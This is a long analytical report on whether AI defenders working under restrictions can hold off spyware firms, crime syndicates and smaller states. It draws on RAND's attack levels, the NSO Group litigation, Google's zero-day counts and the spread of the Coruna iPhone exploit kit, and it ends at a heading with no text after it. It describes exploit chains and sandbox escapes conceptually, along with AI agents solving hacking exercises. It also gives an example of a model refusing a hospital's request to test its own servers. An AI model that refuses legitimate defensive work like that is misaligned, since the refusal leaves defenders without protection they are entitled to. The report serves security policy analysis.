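# Middle-tier adversaries: can restricted AI defenders hold against spyware firms, crime syndicates and smaller states?

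## Who the middle-tier adversaries are and what a restricted defender is

A middle-tier adversary is an attacker with far more money, staff and infrastructure than a lone hacker or a small terrorist cell, but far less than a leading state. Examples include spyware companies, ransomware groups, drug cartels, scam syndicates and smaller countries, with resources that range from millions of dollars to billions. They matter to AI safety because, if developers make the first powerful AI systems safe by limiting what those systems do, the systems may be unable to protect people from attackers who use AI without such limits.

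Whether a restricted defender can hold looks fairly easy to answer for the weakest and strongest adversaries. A large company with a restricted AI can still outspend a lone hacker many times over, and hardly any company, whatever its AI, can count on keeping out a great power that has made it a top priority. The answer is less clear for the adversaries in between. Most of the public evidence about them comes from computer security, so any answer will be better supported for hacked phones and stolen files than for attacks with drones or pathogens.

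### How RAND grades an attack

The usual scale for ranking attacks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND of how thieves might steal an AI company's model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. The study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

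| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access to the target |
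| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

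The middle tier sits at OC3 and OC4. (RAND also puts insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, at OC3. They have little money, but a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a criminal syndicate.) OC4 attackers have only ten times the budget of OC3 attackers, a smaller step than the ones above and below it. Their ten million dollars, spread over a hundred people for a year, comes to $100,000 each. That is roughly a salary, so they must already own most of their tools. The more important difference is that OC4 attackers have state backing. RAND judged about a dozen of its 38 ways to steal model weights likely out of reach for nonstate attackers but feasible for states.

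These definitions describe single operations, and one organisation can run several kinds. RAND's examples include capable hacker groups whose untargeted or low-priority attacks count only as OC2. A syndicate with $100 million may well prefer thousands of cheap attacks to a hundred careful ones. A poor country can also mount an OC4 operation if it cares enough about the target. RAND repeats an estimate, from a 2015 BBC story about a defector, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If that is roughly right, the whole sum would pay for 40 to 80 attacks at the OC4 ceiling. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred a year. Even $800 million would fall short of the ceiling for one OC5 operation, although an operation of that size runs over several years.

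Some of the money buys knowledge of software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch (corrected software), which protects only the machines that install it. Patch lag is the time between a flaw becoming usable by an attacker and its repair on the target's own machines. An attacker who can afford zero-days strikes before the patch exists, while a poorer one can wait for the announcement and attack whoever has not updated. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely through the Chrome browser, which would be half of an OC3 budget. But RAND also warns against reading too much into such prices, because states with standing infrastructure reuse a capability many times and pay far less for each further attack. The warning should apply equally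 to a company that sells one exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) to a dozen customers.

The figures in the table date from 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted them unchanged in July 2026, but AI has been reducing the people and time an operation needs. Another RAND team had earlier given novices and technically trained volunteers a set of hacking exercises, eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder exercises. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), AI agents running on Claude models solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The result suggests that skilled labour is becoming a weaker barrier, but it does not show that an OC2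 budget is now enough for an OC3 attack on a guarded network, because the target machines were passive and no defender was watching. AI agents also do not provide the legal cover listed in the last column.

### Firms, criminals and smaller states

Two attackers with equal budgets can be very different opponents, because each kind is short of something else.

Firms that sell attack tools are strongest in skill. A spyware company employs people to find zero-days, and its customers, mostly governments, pay enough for it to spend years on a product. Its legal cover depends on its home government, which permits its exports and can stop doing so. It controls no territory. Because it has offices, bank accounts and named directors, victims can sue it and foreign governments can sanction it.

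Criminal organisations vary more. Americans reported losing over $20.8 billion to online crime in 2025, according to a White House figure in HSToday's *President Trump Expands Federal Cyber Efforts Against Transnational Criminal Networks*. Those losses are spread across a great many gangs, but they give an idea of the money available. Ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, have experienced intruders. Cartels and scam syndicates have less technical skill of their own but can buy it. Criminal groups are usually impatient because they need their attacks to make money. They have no legal protection, though officials sometimes shield them. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an August 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, describes scam compounds with suspected ties to, or at least tacit approval from, the Cambodian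 and Thai ruling elite. Some criminals also control territory by force. The same commentary reports that technology companies fear reprisals against their staff if they help to fight the cartels, a fear that a spyware company would be unlikely to inspire.

Smaller states have their own territory, police and courts that can refuse extradition, which spyware firms and crime syndicates must borrow or do without. They can keep a team on one target for a year without results. They have less money than a great power and fewer of the specialists that OC5 calls for. Sanctions can make money the tighter constraint, which is partly why North Korean state hackers steal.

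The three kinds of adversary are hard to separate. CSIS describes heavy overlap between gangs and state-sponsored hackers in Russia, Chinese operators who commit crimes on the side for their own profit, and criminal groups that states fund, direct or coerce. A ransomware group backed by an intelligence service may have OC3 staff and some OC4 advantages. The advantages an attacker has at the time of an attack matter more to a defender than the attacker's label.

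### What restricts the defender

A restricted defender uses AI limited by refusals, withheld models, capped abilities, required human approval, or law. An unrestricted attacker uses AI with no working limits of this kind. Such AI can be easy to get, since anyone may download, run and alter an open-weight model. The model runs on the user's own computers, so outsiders have less chance to monitor misuse, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. An attacker can also get unrestricted AI by stealing a model's weights. RAND found that a thief would need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

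The most familiar limit on defenders is refusal. A hospital engineer asks a model for code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's own server, to find out whether an outsider could reach it. The model declines because an intruder might ask in the same words. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains the underlying difficulty, which is that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps both the person who patches it and the person who exploits it. Unless a developer can tell the two apart, restricting attackers also restricts defenders.

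A developer can also limit who can use a whole model. In 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview, a model with strong offensive hacking abilities, only to selected users. This barely restricts the defenders who were selected, but all others can't use the model at all.

Capped abilities are limited inside the system, so it cannot do the thing at all or does it only under special conditions. A system that merely refuses still has the skill, and a clever prompt may bring it out. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, gives the example of an AI whose routine operations look for strategies within one domain only. Such a system might search a program for flaws without ever considering, as an attacker's AI would, that a phone call to the help desk would get an intruder in faster.

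A restricted defender may also need human approval before it acts. An AI agent that notices an intruder moving through a company's network at three in the morning has to wait for a person to agree before it disconnects the affected machines. One such delay may do little harm, but the harm grows with the number of attacks. *Offense at Scale*, from the security firm Irregular, predicts that the first failures inside defending organisations will be of this kind, as the volume of alerts exceeds what analysts can sort.

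The law restricts defenders regardless of what their AI can do. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, even if the system belongs to a thief. A bank that traces its stolen files to a criminal's server may not break in and delete them. Lawyers call such a break-in "hacking back", and American companies have historically had to defend themselves without it, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

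The United States is now loosening that ban a little. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August, lets vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the programme and must approve each operation in writing before a company may act. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an armed attack under international law. A company that finds it has entered an American's computer must stop and report it.

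The length of the queue depends partly on those blurred lines between states and criminals. The memorandum excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS reads it more strictly, as forbidding action against state-associated groups, and warns that establishing a group's ties could take months of intelligence work, by which time an operation may no longer be possible. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at the firms able to act at scale will accept such ill-defined legal risks. The old bar still applies to most American defenders. By mid-October, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, the government was still filling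 the programme's top posts and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

### Why a minimally aligned AI would carry these limits

A minimally aligned AI is one that its makers trust with particular tasks and little else. Yudkowsky's classic argument for restricting such an AI is that each increase in power adds danger, so the people who build the first sufficiently advanced AI should have it carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later AIs from destroying the world. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AI. A plan that looks safe from outside may still require the AI to search every possible strategy for reaching a goal. He wants the AI to do this rarely and only with permission, and he wants operators to check the result before it is used.

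Capped abilities and human approval follow directly from this reasoning. Companies today use refusals and withheld models more because they worry about their customers than because they worry about the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. A hospital that cannot get an exploit tested is in the same position whether the developer distrusts the hospital or the model. But a developer can lift a limit on customers by checking who they are, as it does for selected users, while vetting customers does not make an untrustworthy model safe to use. Today's defenders may therefore have an easier time than defenders who depend on a minimally aligned AI would, so current evidence may not fully apply to the latter.

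Developers may not keep such limits. The essay *Bounded AI might be viable* complains that the largest laboratories have no interest in systems that are safe because they are bounded. Others doubt that restricted systems could defend well enough. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists people's lack of trust in good AIs among the reasons those AIs might fail to stop bad ones.

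### Four questions for any case

Whether a restricted defender held is seldom a matter of yes or no, and it helps to ask four things about each attack.

A patch may protect only those who install it in the first week. If AI makes each attack cheaper, as Irregular expects, smaller organisations that were never worth a sophisticated attacker's time will become worthwhile targets, and they tend to lack a security team.

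A company can eventually beat an attacker and still leave many people worse off. The defence takes up staff and causes delays, and a cautious defender may take machines offline unnecessarily. The attacker may also reach victims before the defence works.

A restriction on a defender's AI matters only where the defender would have done better without it, and often that won't be the case. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tricks played on employees would work even for OC1 attackers, mainly because of human and organisational failures on the defender's side. A company that loses its files in one of these ways would probably have lost them with an unrestricted AI too.

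The break point is the level of attacker resources above which a restricted defender no longer protects a given target at an acceptable loss. There is some reason to look for it between OC3 and OC4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that an AI company could guard its research secrets against OC3 attackers and still be recognisably a company. For OC4 and above, they list isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and say that some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help. If other targets follow the same pattern, an ordinary company would start to fail at about the point where its attacker has a state's backing, even if the company's AI never refused a request.

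## NSO Group: a spyware company against Apple and WhatsApp

NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, a program that lets a government read a chosen person's phone. More is public about NSO than about most middle-tier adversaries, because the messaging app WhatsApp sued it in 2019 and its executives later had to testify about prices and methods. NSO's opponents, Apple, Google and Meta (which owns WhatsApp), are some of the richest companies in the world. They write the software that spyware firms attack and can repair it themselves, whereas a hospital has to wait for its suppliers. Most other defenders would probably do worse against an equally well-funded attacker.

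### What NSO sells

A spyware company finds flaws in phones and apps, or buys them from outsiders, and combines them into an exploit chain that gives control of a device. The customer, usually a police force or an intelligence agency, picks the target and gets the contents of the phone. Ramon Eshkar, an NSO vice-president, testified that Pegasus could download all of a phone's user data, and Courthouse News reported that he meant everything except the operating system.

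Between 2018 and 2020, European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, according to testimony reported in The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*. Hacking a phone outside the customer's own country cost another $1 million or $2 million. The basic price comes to about $470,000 per device, and less per victim if the customer switches to new phones after finishing with the old ones. RAND allows up to $10 million for an OC4 operation. A government with nobody who can find software flaws could buy the work of a company with many such people for less than that.

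NSO could charge so little because it sold the same methods to many customers. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* describes a Meta document, based partly on NSO's data, that estimated NSO's revenue from breaking into WhatsApp at $61.7 million between the second quarter of 2018 and the second quarter of 2020. The estimated profit was between $21.3 million and $40.2 million, depending on how research costs are counted. The lower figure therefore subtracts at least $18.9 million in research costs, or more than $8 million a year. That is close to a whole OC4 budget for one way into phones, and NSO still made a profit. NSO dismissed the material as half-truths and one-sided claims by Meta.

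NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt after the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2021, according to The Record. American investors have since bought the company. It depends on a single product, Pegasus, which made up all of its sales in 2025, according to an NSO court filing quoted in *WhatsApp disrupted spear phishing attempts, asks court to hold NSO in contempt* (2026).

### How a zero-click infection works

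A phone processes data that strangers send it before its owner touches anything. For example, it sets up incoming calls and unpacks pictures to make previews. A zero-click attack exploits a flaw in the code that does this processing, so it needs no action by the victim.

The flaw is often in how a program handles memory. The attacker sends data that misstates its own size, and the program writes past the end of the memory it set aside, overwriting whatever is next to it. If the attacker has arranged the data carefully enough, the phone runs the attacker's instructions. This usually gives the attacker control of only one app. Phones keep each app in a sandbox, a compartment closed off from the rest of the system, so the attacker needs a second flaw to get out and perhaps a third to take over the operating system, which the attacker must do before the spyware can read everything on the phone.

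NSO's executives acknowledged at trial that Pegasus's financial value depended on infecting phones in this way (Swift, 2025, *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware*). Customers would pay for it because the target doesn't have to click on anything, so avoiding suspicious links offers no protection.

If the phone's maker fixes any one of the flaws in an exploit chain, the chain stops working on updated phones until the seller finds a replacement for that flaw. The maker may find the flaw in its own tests or remove it by accident while rewriting the code. Each attack also risks exposing the chain, because it may leave traces on a phone that an investigator later examines. A company that sold its best chain to everyone would probably lose it quickly, so sellers have reason to charge a lot and limit the number of targets.

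### WhatsApp v. NSO

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to attack about 1,400 phones. The targets did not have to answer, and the only sign they might have noticed was a series of missed calls, according to Lawfare's *Lessons (So Far) From WhatsApp v. NSO*. WhatsApp closed the flaw on 13 May. Meta later claimed the cost of 12 days' work to release a patch and lock NSO out, while NSO said a patch had gone out within 48 hours, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both figures count from the discovery of the attack. NSO's revenue from hacking WhatsApp began in the second quarter of 2018, so the company seems to have had some way in for about a year before the discovery.

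One document from the case listed 1,223 targets in 51 countries, 423 of them in Mexico. WhatsApp's owner worked with the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates spyware, and identified more than 100 incidents in which the target appeared to be a journalist or a human rights activist. It warned all the targets it had identified, closed the accounts of NSO employees and sued the company in October 2019.

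The patch and the lawsuit did not stop NSO. Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* reports that NSO executives admitted at trial that they kept using WhatsApp to install spyware after the suit began, and that up to tens of thousands of people were affected in total. Davis Polk represented Meta, so this is one side's summary of the testimony. NSO's head of research spoke of thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020. By either account, 1,400 is well short of the full number.

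In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the same law that stops American companies from hacking back. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. On 17 October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471 (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025), which is nine times the compensation.

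After the cut, NSO owed about $4.4 million in total. That is less than the standard price of one Pegasus licence, and about a fifth of the lowest estimate of what NSO earned from WhatsApp. A sum that small would hardly deter a company that expected similar profits again.

The injunction Hamilton issued when she cut the damages is a bigger threat to NSO. NSO may not develop or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp, may not open accounts there, and must destroy any code that depends on the app. NSO asked her to suspend the order during its appeal. It argued that compliance could put it out of business while its competitors faced no such limits, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*. She refused in December 2025, as MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reported.

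NSO is appealing against the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages. In June 2026 the parties were still filing briefs, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that also filed one. Even if WhatsApp wins, other victims may not gain much. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, written before the damages trial, argues that the ruling sets a limited precedent because it relied on penalties for how NSO handled evidence and left important legal questions open.

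Also in June 2026, Meta accused NSO of breaking the injunction by opening test accounts and trying to trick WhatsApp users into following malicious links to outside websites. If the accusation is right, NSO was using a cruder method than in 2019, one that fails when the target doesn't click. WhatsApp may have become harder to break into, or Meta may be catching the crude attacks and missing the others.

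Meta's evidence came from its investigator Andrew Blaich, who connected 23 new accounts to NSO through registration patterns, device information and links to servers NSO was known to control. Meta would not explain the connection in detail because NSO could use the explanation to avoid detection. On 16 October 2026 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, writing that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" in limiting its evidence (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction, as Rijo (2026) stresses in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*.

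Apple had already faced the same problem. It dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024, saying that continuing risked exposing "vital security information". A lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That may be too strong, since WhatsApp did win the main case. But an injunction is less useful if the evidence needed to prove each breach helps the spyware company hide the next one.

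### Serbia and Poland

Pegasus was still getting into phones in 2026. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that someone used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. It also describes a warning that Apple sent to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. The warning is good evidence that somebody targeted him with commercial spyware, but it does not establish which product they used or whether it worked.

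The SHARE Foundation, which led the Serbian investigations, found with help from the Citizen Lab and Amnesty International that attackers had targeted at least 14 people with advanced spyware in 2026, including activists and opposition politicians. The attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March. The injunction would not necessarily have helped any of them, since it covers only WhatsApp and spyware can reach a phone in many other ways.

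In Poland, Prime Minister Donald Tusk wrote on 2 December 2026 that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had collected by eavesdropping on him and others (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The day before, prosecutors had announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. NSO did not answer requests for comment, but it has long denied such claims. In 2024 a spokesperson said that only clients operate the system and that NSO's employees cannot see the intelligence it gathers.

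Amnesty makes a narrower claim than Tusk's. It concludes from NSO's internal documents that the company runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and relay its data, and that it monitors customers' systems. Hamilton's 2024 ruling supports the claim about delivery. She found that NSO's installation server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. None of this proves that NSO's staff read the data Polish agencies collected.

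How much customers depend on NSO to run Pegasus matters to defenders, regardless of what NSO's staff read. If customers need the company's servers and regular help, pressure on NSO alone can interrupt surveillance in many countries at once, whereas customers who ran Pegasus entirely by themselves could keep using it after a court or a blacklist had shut NSO down.

### Google's count for 2025

NSO has several competitors, and Google's yearly count of zero-days gives some idea of what they can do together. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025. Google linked 42 of them to a type of attacker. It firmly attributed 15 to spyware vendors and 12 to state groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025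 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives totals of 18 and 15 because it includes three more probable cases for each group. Google attributed the other nine to criminals who wanted money. 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

The spyware vendors' lead over state groups is too small to show much about which is better at exploiting flaws. Google counts each flaw individually, and several of the exploit chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more, so a single chain could account for the whole difference. Google also has not attributed 48 of the 90 flaws to anyone. If state groups hide their involvement better than vendors do, the true order could easily be the reverse. The count also leaves out every flaw that nobody has caught an attacker using.

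The count doesn't measure harm either, since a flaw used against a single diplomat counts the same as one used against thousands of companies. The division between vendors and states is also partly artificial. Google engineer Clement Lecigne told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states", so an attack that Google attributes to a vendor may well have been a government's idea. The count is better evidence about supply. Private companies now produce usable zero-days in numbers comparable to those of state hacking groups, so a government no longer needs its own hacking group to get them.

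### How well the defences work

Patches protected WhatsApp's users from the 2019 attack, but only after NSO had used it. Patches work best for people the attacker has not yet reached, though they may also stop the attacker from using the same flaw against early victims again.

Phone and browser makers have also made flaws harder to exploit. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that these defenses are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the number. On phones, some attackers now have to chain more flaws together, which gives them more to find or buy, and a patch for any one flaw can break the chain.

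These protections have gaps. Memory corruption still accounted for roughly 35% of the 2025 zero-days. Charrier and colleagues also describe malicious pictures, made for Samsung phones, that people uploaded to a public malware-scanning site between July 2024 and February 2025. The filenames suggested the pictures had arrived over WhatsApp, where a victim would probably have had to tap a picture to download it. Once it was on the phone, a Samsung service opened it automatically, and a single flaw in Samsung's image-reading code gave the attacker access to the phone's stored photos and videos. That code lacked a standard protection that stops a program from jumping to places an attacker has chosen. The service also read pictures without a separate sandbox, so the attacker did not need a long chain of exploits. Google does not name the attacker.

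People who expect to be targeted can do more. Lockdown Mode on iPhones turns off or restricts features that attackers often exploit, such as many kinds of message attachment, and Android has a similar Advanced Protection Mode. Google recommends both, but gives no figures on how often either has stopped an infection. Both make the phone less convenient, and they help only people who know in advance that they are at risk. A rector who supports student protests might guess this, but a relative of an opposition politician might not. Poland's justice minister has named two members of Tusk's family among the targets.

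Threat notifications reach some targets who didn't suspect an attack. Apple sends them, and Google has alerted users to Predator, the spyware of NSO's competitor Intellexa. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025) indicates the scale. A warning usually comes after the attack, too late to prevent data theft, but it lets the target change phones and ask for a forensic examination. It also tells a government's victims that they are being watched. Lawfare's account of the 2019 attack calls WhatsApp's notices the most damaging part of the response for NSO's customers.

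WhatsApp had well over a billion users in 2019, so 1,400 phones is about one in a million, and even tens of thousands would be a tiny share. Most people escaped because no government would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to read their messages. The defences protected them only indirectly, by breaking exploit chains and forcing NSO to look for new flaws, which helps to keep the price high. If the price fell far enough, or if the tools leaked to criminals who attack people in bulk, many more phones would be worth attacking.

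It is harder to estimate how often the defences fail to protect a chosen target, because investigators find successful infections and some failed attempts, but nobody outside the spyware companies knows how many attacks failed. The Serbian case shows that a determined customer could still succeed in 2026, but not that it could succeed against every target. Spyware can also harm people other than the target. Poland's justice minister alleges that a former national prosecutor received weekly reports on the private conversations of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, including matters covered by attorney-client privilege, which would have violated his clients' privacy even if their own phones were never infected.

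AI has little to do with this record so far. Most of what the trial revealed concerns 2018 to 2020, before AI could do much of the work of finding flaws. Charrier and colleagues mention AI only in their forecast for 2026. They expect attackers to use it to find flaws and write exploits faster, and defenders to use it to find and repair flaws first. They don't describe any spyware company using AI this way in 2025, but a company that spends millions a year on finding flaws has obvious reasons to try it and to keep that secret.

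If spyware companies get unrestricted AI, limits on the defenders' AI may matter less in this case than in others, because Apple, Google and Meta own the code they need to test and an AI developer can easily check who they are. How much faster they could patch with the strongest models is a separate question. The limits could be worse for the small groups that examine victims' phones, because a model may refuse to take apart spyware for them.

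## The Coruna exploit kit: how a state-grade tool reached criminals

High prices protect most phone owners from spyware only while the tools stay with the people who paid for them. During 2025, a customer of a surveillance company used Coruna, a toolkit for breaking into iPhones, followed by a suspected Russian espionage group and then Chinese criminals seeking cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) documented this spread in March 2026, and other researchers have since argued that the kit began as a tool for the US government.

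### Three users in ten months

An exploit kit packages one or more exploit chains with code that checks each visiting device and launches the chain that fits. Coruna had 23 exploits in five full chains. Together they covered more than four years of iPhone software, from iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

An attack began when someone opened a web page, and the victim did not have to tap anything on it. A script identified the phone's model and software version, and a first exploit ran the attackers' code inside the browser. Further exploits got past Apple's protections against hijacked programs, escaped the browser's sandbox and took over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

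Google's researchers first captured part of an exploit chain in February 2025. They do not name the surveillance company or its customer. The chain exploited a browser flaw that Apple had fixed more than a year earlier, in iOS 17.3, released on 22 January 2024.

The same code turned up that summer (in July, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*) in a hidden frame on many Ukrainian websites, from online shops to sellers of industrial equipment. The suspected Russian group delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google worked with Ukraine's computer emergency team to clean up the sites.

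By December a criminal group operating from China had put the kit on many fake finance and gambling sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones from any country. One site imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The malware searched notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", and most of its add-on modules stole from cryptocurrency apps.

The criminals once carelessly deployed a developer's version of the kit with the internal names still in it, which is how Google learned the name Coruna. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, some comments in the criminals' malware look as if a language model wrote them. If so, AI helped with the part that steals money, which is far easier to write than the exploits.

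### Who built it

Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told WIRED that Coruna "took millions of dollars to develop" and resembles code that others have publicly attributed to the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes his remarks. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that Trenchant, the company's hacking division, had developed at least part of the kit. Both spoke anonymously, and L3Harris did not respond to TechCrunch, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

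The best technical evidence comes from the Russian security company Kaspersky, which in 2023 discovered a spying campaign against iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi and named it Operation Triangulation. Coruna exploits two of the same flaws, but that alone proves little, because the details had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky's *Coruna* therefore compared the code and found that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the Triangulation exploit, and that the other four share its framework.

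The updated exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023, even though Apple had fixed the underlying flaws before then. Kaspersky attributes this to the developers rebuilding old and new exploits from the same source code, which put checks meant for the new exploits into the old one. Somebody was apparently still maintaining the kit in about December 2023. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both campaigns.

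This connects Coruna to the people behind Triangulation but not to a country. Russia's government blamed the US National Security Agency for Triangulation in June 2023 (The Hacker News, 2026), but an accusation from a rival state is weak evidence. The case for an American origin rests mainly on iVerify's reading of the code and on the two former employees. Because these sources agree, an American origin is likely, but nobody has confirmed it.

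### The contractor insider

Peter Williams, an Australian executive at Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing the company's trade secrets. He admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a fairly ordinary commercial arrangement, with written contracts, a payment for each initial sale and further payments for support.

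Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or at most $500,000 each. His employer lost $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component. RAND's illustrative price for a Chrome exploit is also $500,000. A well-funded criminal group could afford stolen components at that price, even if it could never have paid to develop them.

The broker was Operation Zero, which SecurityWeek describes as offering tens of millions for Android and iPhone exploits. The US Treasury sanctioned it on the day of the sentencing and said the broker had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk.

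Williams, a Trenchant executive, sold exploits to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian espionage group later used Coruna, which Trenchant reportedly helped to build. The two events may be connected, but the Justice Department's announcement does not mention Coruna, and ClearanceJobs notes that it remains unclear which tools Williams stole. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that his lawyer maintained that Williams sold only products he thought "least likely to create harm". That would be an odd description of Coruna, but a defence lawyer had a clear motive to play down the harm.

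The theory also does not fully explain how the kit reached its first known user. The surveillance company whose customer had Coruna in February 2025 might have bought it from Operation Zero, but it might equally have got it from the developer or another broker. Williams remains a plausible but unproven source of the leak.

### How exploits change hands

Exploits can also spread widely without being stolen. In 2026, *Mythical Beasts*, a series from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined the intermediaries in the exploit trade through anonymous interviews with researchers, hacking companies and brokers. Brokers buy flaws or single exploits from the people who find them and sell them to governments, spyware companies or other brokers. Resellers take a finished product, often rebrand it, and add training or technical support so that less skilled customers can use it.

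Intermediaries can get products past trade restrictions. Bangladesh prohibits direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021, a company in the group behind the Predator spyware sold to a broker operating from the British Virgin Islands, and the broker supplied Bangladesh. Each extra intermediary makes it harder for the maker to know who ends up with the product, and for the buyer to know where it came from.

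Interviewees told the Atlantic Council that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent to an exploit's price. Three resales would therefore raise the price by 33 to 52 percent. The think tank argues that such markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states. That seems doubtful for single exploits, since even a 52 percent markup would raise the price of a $500,000 exploit to only about $760,000. It is more plausible for complete systems, since a reseller of NSO's Pegasus added nearly $1.5 million to the price it charged Poland's anti-corruption bureau.

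Resale also keeps old exploits in circulation. Buyers mostly want ways into iPhones and Android phones, which tempts brokers to sell the same exploit to several vendors. The chief executive of the spyware company Memento Labs has said that a client misused old variants of its malware. Google could not determine how Coruna spread, but suspects "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits".

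A patched exploit is worth little to a spy whose target installs updates, but it can still be worth a lot to a criminal, who can attack any phone that hasn't been updated. If one visitor in fifty has an outdated iPhone, a site with a million visitors offers 20,000 possible victims. Once an exploit is patched, spies therefore have a reason to part with it, and criminals can begin to make money by using it in bulk.

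The Atlantic Council wants the United States and Britain to make brokers disclose their suppliers, investors and subcontractors when they seek government contracts for such tools. This could help with brokers who depend on Western customers, but it would have little effect on Operation Zero. In an earlier edition of its report, the Atlantic Council counted 561 entities in the spyware market across 46 countries, so a seller who dislikes one country's rules has many other places to go.

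### What AI does to an exploit's shelf life

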